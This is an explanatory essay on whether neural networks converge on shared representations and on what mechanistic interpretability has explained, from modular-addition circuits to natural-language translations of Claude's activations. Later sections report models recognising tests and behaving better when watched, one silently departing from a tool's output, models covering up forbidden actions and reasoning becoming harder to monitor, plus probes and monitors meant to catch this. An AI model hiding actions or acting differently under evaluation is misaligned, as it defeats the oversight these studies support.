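The best-known version comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks converge on the same statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks gradually recover the reality that produces them.

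To test this, Huh and colleagues needed to compare networks whose units have nothing obvious in common. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that produced the most similar activity in a vision network. They did the same for its caption in a language model, and scored the picture by the fraction of the ten that appeared in both lists. Unrelated networks would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

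The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision networks. But the highest scores were about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is noise or a real disagreement. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike.

They suggest several causes. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training seems to favour simple solutions. They also show mathematically how convergence could happen. Some networks learn to tell whether two things occurred close together, and under certain assumptions the similarity between their representations of a and b comes to equal

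log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

plus a constant. Here P(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If lighthouses and waves occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, the value is log 8, or about 2.1. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one sentence, this number would be the same for pictures as for text, and both kinds of network would learn the same similarities.

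Words and images don't always convey the same things. Huh and colleagues note that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also admit that networks may be converging partly because the people who build them have similar tastes and want machines that resemble humans.

### How the answer depends on the measure

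*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Many measures compare all the distances or similarities among the items at once, and these give even two unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of units. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 24 layers in one and 32 in the other, there are 768 chances of a lucky match. Better networks tend to be larger, so both effects would make them look more alike even if they weren't.

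To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the score each time to see how high it could get by luck. If luck rarely produced more than 0.3, they rescaled a score of 0.4 to (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14.

After the correction, the trend largely disappeared from the measures that compare all the data points at once. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of this kind, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure that counts shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks' representations become more alike in which things are close to one another, but not in how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

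The neighbours may not be close, though. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that with only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may include pictures that have little to do with cars. When they searched among 15 million pictures, the score for one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision network's nearest neighbours were now cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's were captions about the same make of car. The two kinds of network matched on broad categories but arranged the details differently.

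*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that this fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter. That is true, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed steady when they counted the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten. But strictness can't be the whole explanation, because the same strict test gave scores between 0.35 and 0.62 when they compared two vision networks or two language models. They also found that among recent language models, better reasoning no longer came with a closer resemblance to vision networks, although the vision networks in that comparison were not improving.

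*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a wider form of convergence. For each network, the researchers joined all the items with the set of links that had the smallest total length, then counted how many links two networks had in common. After the correction for chance, better networks shared more links. So the agreement extends beyond each item's nearest neighbours to how the whole collection is connected. When the researchers also required the shared links to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend towards greater agreement among better networks flattened.

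Networks with similar internal structure could share a mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that this similarity doesn't by itself show that the networks represent a single underlying reality. To show that, researchers would need a way to determine what an internal pattern represents, perhaps by studying how a network uses it in a task.

### A network that predicted orbits

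Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. They simulated planets orbiting stars according to Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. It predicted the orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on a planet. If it had been using something like Newton's law, it should have learned this easily. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each set of solar systems they tried.

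Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. When learning something new about board positions, they tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same next moves. This shortcut makes sense for a network that only has to predict legal moves, but it leaves out much of what is on the board.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply that the failure came from how the data was encoded. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random code. The network therefore had to learn that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. It only partly did, so it couldn't compute the distances that gravity depends on. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up.

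With these changes, what the network learned depended on how much of the past it could see. Given a long stretch of the orbit, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. When it could see only the most recent positions, it came to represent forces. This makes sense, because over a short time interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

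If a planet's coordinate goes from 9 to 10 in one time step, it would reach 11 in the next if no force acted on the planet. If it reaches only 10.8, gravity accounts for the missing 0.2. A network that isn't given the earlier orbit has to compute this pull.

The reply shows that transformers can learn something like Newton's law. But Liu and colleagues limited the network's input because they already knew that the law requires only the current and previous positions. This constraint was much more general than that of Lemos and colleagues, who had built in forces between pairs of bodies.

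Newton's law may also be an unfair standard for a network that only has to predict orbits. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so an ellipse was enough. But Kepler's ellipses are also a short theory, and Vafa's network did not find them either. Its failure confirms Marr's warning especially clearly, because the network predicted the data well, yet someone who studied only the network could have concluded that the data had no short theory.

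### Two networks that drew the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that behaved almost identically. The first drew a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was drawn by a small network that turned each point's coordinates into a colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and the site randomly changed the networks that drew them to produce the next generation.

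Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture to draw the same skull. The two networks produced nearly indistinguishable pictures but differed internally. In the bred network, changing a single weight could open or close the skull's mouth while leaving the rest intact. In the trained network, most such changes distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits up information that belongs together, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another. They suspect that large networks have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at learning and creating new things.

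The experiment is good evidence that the way a network learns can affect its internal structure even when its design and output stay the same, but it is weaker evidence about large networks. The trained network saw only one picture, so its training didn't reward treating the mouth as a separate part. Training a network to draw thousands of skulls with their mouths open or shut might. The bred networks also had an advantage, since a network that produced sensible variations was more likely to have descendants that visitors liked. And gradient descent has produced a shared part in a large network, Goodfire's addition module in Llama, which is used for several kinds of question, though nobody knows how typical either that module or the skull experiment is.

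### Where shared structure might come from

If networks share some structure, it might come from the data, from the way people build and train networks, or from something that any intelligent system needs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says researchers don't yet agree on what networks are converging to. It also argues that the networks alone are unlikely to explain the similarity, because a representation depends on both the network and the data it receives.

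The data probably explain much of the structure that networks share. Hasson and colleagues warn against treating the structure inside a face-recognition network as a property of the network, since much of it reflects how real faces vary. Simon and colleagues note that photographs and sounds have statistical patterns in common, and that texts in many languages have a few very common words and a great many rare ones. They suggest that people who study networks may really be studying the data. If so, a short theory might exist, but it would be a theory of images or of language, and we would learn about intelligence from it only indirectly. Researchers could test this by training the same networks on artificial data with different patterns and checking whether the shared structure changed.

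The training could matter just as much. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Architecture therefore seems not to explain the similarity, but the generators were also trained in similar ways. The example of the two skulls suggests that researchers should vary the learning rule too. A structure that appeared only under gradient descent might be missing from brains. It would belong in a theory of how networks learn, such as the one theorists are building from solvable models of training.

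Showing that a structure belongs to intelligence itself would require a proof as general as Carnot's. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a theorem of this kind. Roughly, any agent that keeps making good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what, whatever the agent is made of and however it learned. The orbit network is not a counterexample, because it was good at only one task. The theorem doesn't determine how the agent stores its causal model or how long the model has to be, and an agent in a complicated world might need a very long one.

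## What taking networks apart has explained

Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a sufficiently capable agent has learned what causes what, but finding out how a particular network stores that knowledge requires looking inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually begin by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correlate with something recognisable, such as a word being a verb. They then trace how the weights combine features in one layer to produce those in later layers. Finally, they test their account by altering a feature and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

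Altering two networks can reveal a difference between them even when they give the same answers on every ordinary test. One of the two small adding networks described earlier computes the whole sum in its first hidden unit, and the other copies one number into each hidden unit. Both answer 3 when given 1 and 2. If we switch off the second hidden unit in each, the first network still answers 3, but the other answers 1.

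Finding features is harder in large networks because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of all the units as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list. They hope each pattern will stand for one thing.

### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known complete analysis is of a small transformer that adds modulo 113. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112, and the correct answer is their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly got all of these right while failing on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the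 other sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

Adding modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. Let w be 2π/113, the angle of one hour. Turning the hand through 100 hours and then 20 more takes it once round and on to 7. The network uses this method, but with faster hands, for which w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. For inputs a and b, it does the following:

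1. It looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which give the positions of a and b on the circle.
2. It combines them to get cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up the scores from several values of k and picks the answer with the highest total.

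The third step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each answer, so the weights can store them.

The score is highest for the right answer because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. The angle is k(a+b−c)/113 turns, so 113 must divide k(a+b−c). Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, 113 must divide a+b−c. Only one c between 0 and 112 makes that true. For 100 + 20, that c is 7, because 120 − 7 = 113.

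With perfect arithmetic, one value of k would be enough, but some wrong answers would come very close. When k is 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is out by 112/113 of a turn, which is almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998. The network used five values of k, and an answer that nearly ties on one of them does worse on others. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
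|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| Wrong by 8 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| Wrong by 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than the one in the last row, so the right answer leads by about 2.4. With a single value of k, the margin would be less than 0.002.

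The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. Its internal activity rises and falls in regular waves as the inputs increase. When Nanda and colleagues replaced its final scores with ones from their formula, the already tiny loss on new sums fell by about four fifths. Removing the five frequencies made the network no better than chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved its performance.

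The analysis also explained grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do using only the circular method, and found that this improved steadily well before the jump in test scores. The jump came when weight decay shrank the weights that held the memorised answers, so the test scores alone made it look as if the network had learned to add suddenly.

### Another way to add

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can learn a different procedure, which they called the pizza. The network averages the two numbers' positions on the circle, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. Pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so each answer gets two thin slices of the pizza, opposite each other. The method works badly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is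 then near the centre, where all the slices meet. Using several values of k helps, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

The procedure a network learned depended on its width and how freely it could shift attention between the inputs, and some networks used more than one. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that all these procedures are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Even for this tiny task, the case for universality depends on how much detail one uses to describe the procedures.

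### Whether the investigators found a new idea

The mathematics in Nanda and colleagues' account is old. The formulas for adding angles go back many centuries, and Joseph Fourier showed how to break patterns into waves about two hundred years ago. But nobody had known that a network would use this mathematics to add. Unlike Benson-Tilsen's investigator, who had never heard of a hash table, Nanda and colleagues already had the concepts they needed to recognise what the network was doing.

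Other tasks have been harder to analyze. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied networks that learned other kinds of modular arithmetic. According to the paper, exact analysis is likely to be difficult because some of these operations have no known formula as convenient as the one for addition.

The mathematics researchers use can affect what they find in a network, as a dispute about shuffling shows. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task" and studies a wider family of tasks, including combining two shuffles of the same set of objects. It explains the networks using representation theory, which describes each shuffle with a table of numbers. Later that year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on the same kind of task and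 concluded that the networks sorted shuffles into families called cosets. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and combined them into one that they could use to prove how accurate the networks were. Each earlier team had probably seen the part that its own mathematics described well.

But an investigator who knew no trigonometry could still have learned something from the small network. The waves are obvious in a plot of its activity, and they would have been a strong hint that the network represents numbers as points on a circle.

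### How Claude adds

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the most detailed attempt to take a large language model apart, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Fortune (2025) describes, they trained a second model to stand in for parts of Haiku. The second model works with recognisable features, such as all the conjugations of a verb, instead of individual units. The researchers could then trace which features led to a particular answer, and check the result by altering the same features in Haiku itself.

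When Claude added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the answer as near 92, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. But when researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as schools teach. It had presumably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and separately learned to add because getting sums right reduced the loss. A model's description of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence of the algorithm it uses.

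This account's accuracy depends on how closely the stand-in matches the original network. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% for the company's best stand-in, which Goodfire says is consistent with Anthropic's results. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

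Researchers also disagree about how the Llama models add. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 8B relies on many rules of thumb, each carried out by a few units that respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range. Goodfire later found numbers arranged on circles in a close relative, Llama 3.1 8B. Both teams altered the models to test their accounts. They may have described some of the same activity in different terms, because the last digit of a number can also be a position on a circle of ten.

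*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists more general difficulties. Nobody knows the right way to divide a network into parts. When researchers let a sparse autoencoder use more features, one feature often splits into several, so it is unclear which set is correct. The autoencoders also leave out a lot. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction from 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers also tend to choose behaviours that look easy to explain, so their successes may make the methods look better than they are.

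### Full explanation or useful tools

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the small adding network, now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In December 2025, he and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, which still felt "far out of reach". They would instead work on problems that matter for safety and measure progress by whether they could do some useful task.

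They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had improved them on standard measures, such as how accurately the features reproduced a network's activity, but they found it hard to say what these improvements meant. They also tested a practical prediction, that detectors built from such features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found it mostly wrong.

Their example of what works came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly on the company's existing alignment tests, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team identified a pattern of activity that accompanied this recognition and subtracted it while the model was running. Claude then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. One can find such a pattern by comparing a model's average activity on texts about being tested with its average on other texts, without explaining how the model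 recognises a test or decides what to do.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply by an OpenAI researcher, argues for continuing to seek a full explanation. It compares practical methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works, which leaves you unable to predict when it might break again. Someone who understands why a method works can expect it to carry over to future models, or can at least see when it won't. The post also reports progress since 2022, when researchers traced one simple behaviour to more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. By training new models with far fewer connections, the OpenAI team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. But these models are small and built to be readable, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

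A commenter on that post doubts that full understanding is possible, because AI systems absorb much of the world's great detail and no person can keep it all in mind. This is close to Marr's worry about problems with no short theory. Answering any one question with certainty would be just as difficult, since one would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network affects the answer. The objection is persuasive against complete understanding, but people understand cars and hearts without knowing every detail, and most of those who want a full explanation would probably settle for that kind of understanding.

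AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is more pessimistic, and suggests that more than a decade of research has produced little because networks are not like clockwork. But the adding network is much like clockwork, so the objection can't be true of all networks. A commenter on the DeepMind post thinks that a science of intelligence is still worth attempting, and that researchers who ask how useful their work will be within ten years are unlikely to make discoveries like Newton's or Darwin's.

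### Translating activity into English

Anthropic's team has also moved towards practical work. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey explains that companies can learn less than before from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its activity into text is going well.

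*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the translation works. One copy of Claude receives the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at some point in a text and writes a few short paragraphs about that activity. A second copy sees only the paragraphs and tries to reproduce the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reproduction is accurate, so the first learns to write things that help the second. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activity and 1 means reproducing the numbers exactly, the pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

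The translations have helped solve real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

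In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to give 492 when the right answer was 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. Tracing the features confirmed this, and showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

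Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited a translation to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the translation indicated that the model would rhyme this with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse and made matching changes, such as carrots to cheese. They converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. The edit worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

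However, the translations often contain false statements. For example, one described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a chronicle that it didn't mention. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the translations of several neighbouring words. Training did not reduce the rate of false statements, probably because it rewards text that helps the second copy, whether or not it is true. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach adds that the translation depends on the layer examined, and that training a model to have innocent-looking translations might only teach it to fool the translator.

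Researchers can catch a false statement about a text by reading the text, but they can't check statements about what the model believes this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested these indirectly. They correctly predicted that the translations would mention being tested more often during tests than during real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. On one set of programming problems, Dubach reports, the translations indicated that Claude recognised a test 26% of the time, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. This is good evidence that the translations contain information about whether the model recognises a test, though any single statement may be wrong.

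### What a theory could take from these findings

If people need the right concepts before they can understand intelligence, interpretability should mostly find things that researchers can already name. Much of the evidence fits this, since the analysis of the adding network relied on trigonometry and the translations have to be in English. If a model used an idea that no human has had, the translator might describe it clumsily in familiar terms or leave it out. Some methods can't find new ideas, because researchers choose a concept in advance and train a simple detector, called a probe, to look for it.

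One small experiment suggests, however, that people can learn something from a network that they didn't already know. Nanda and colleagues mention research showing that AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts early in its training, but those researchers had to know the concepts to look for them. In 2023 Lisa Schut and others instead searched AlphaZero for patterns that were characteristic of its own games and not of human ones. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples, and used them to choose chess positions. Four grandmasters studied the positions along with AlphaZero's moves, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kinds. The experiment had no comparison group, and nobody could put the patterns fully into words.

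Those who expect explanation to follow building can also point out that familiar parts may combine in unfamiliar ways. The study of Claude found that it adds by combining a rough estimate with a calculation of the last digit. Both methods were already known, but no textbook teaches children to add by combining them. Such findings could lead to a theory, much as Kepler's ellipses led to Newton's. They are not a theory yet, because nobody can say which of them would hold for other networks or for brains.

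Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will help with this, and the adding network shows how. Interpretability research revealed that the network used waves, but not why training had led to them. Later in 2023, Depen Morwani and colleagues proved a result about a simpler kind of network that learns the same task. When the size of the weights is limited, the networks that score the right answer above the best wrong answer by the largest margin have hidden units that each respond to a single frequency. Since training often favours large margins, this helps to explain the waves. Researchers had to find the waves before anyone thought of proving this, and the explanation is still incomplete. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) said that fully understanding how transformers do modular addition remained difficult, particularly in theory.

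Interpretability would therefore discover what networks have learned, and learning mechanics would explain why they learned it and when other networks will learn the same thing. This approach has worked for a network trained only to add. To apply it to language models, theorists would need a much better account of the training data.

### What safety requires

People who want AI to be safe don't always need a theory of intelligence, or even a full account of one network. Explaining a single incident takes the least theory. When Claude answered in Russian, the researchers needed a plausible idea of the cause and an independent way to check it, which the faulty examples provided. They could explain the incident even though the translations were partly false and nobody knew how Claude chooses a language in general.

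Detecting dangerous behaviour takes somewhat more, because a detector has to be right about cases that nobody has examined. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls probes "a really simple, really boring technique" that works, and recommends using several different safety checks together. Suppose 10 out of a million conversations are dangerous, and a probe catches 9 of them but also flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It will flag about 1,009 conversations, of which more than 99% are harmless. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 8 dangerous conversations and one false alarm, if the two checks made their mistakes independently. But two probes that read the same activity might well make the same mistakes, and someone who doesn't know what a probe responds to can't tell how likely that is.

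Detectors also need examples to learn from, and the worst behaviour may be something no model has done yet. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools based on their internal activity, but Lindsey says these are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for hidden flaws in the company's safety work. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wrote in September that checking models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps ones based on interpretability.

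Predicting how a new model will behave requires the most theory, because there is nothing to examine until someone trains it. Findings about earlier models help only if the new one works in the same way. Someone who had studied only Nanda's network would have expected the next one to multiply sines and cosines too, but a small change to its attention could have made it use the pizza algorithm instead. Both methods give the right answers, so the mistake would be harmless for addition, but a similar mistake about a language model might do harm.

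Developers can't yet make such predictions even when they choose the training themselves. Lindsey writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts, and one of his team's aims now is to predict which kinds of training will have wider effects.
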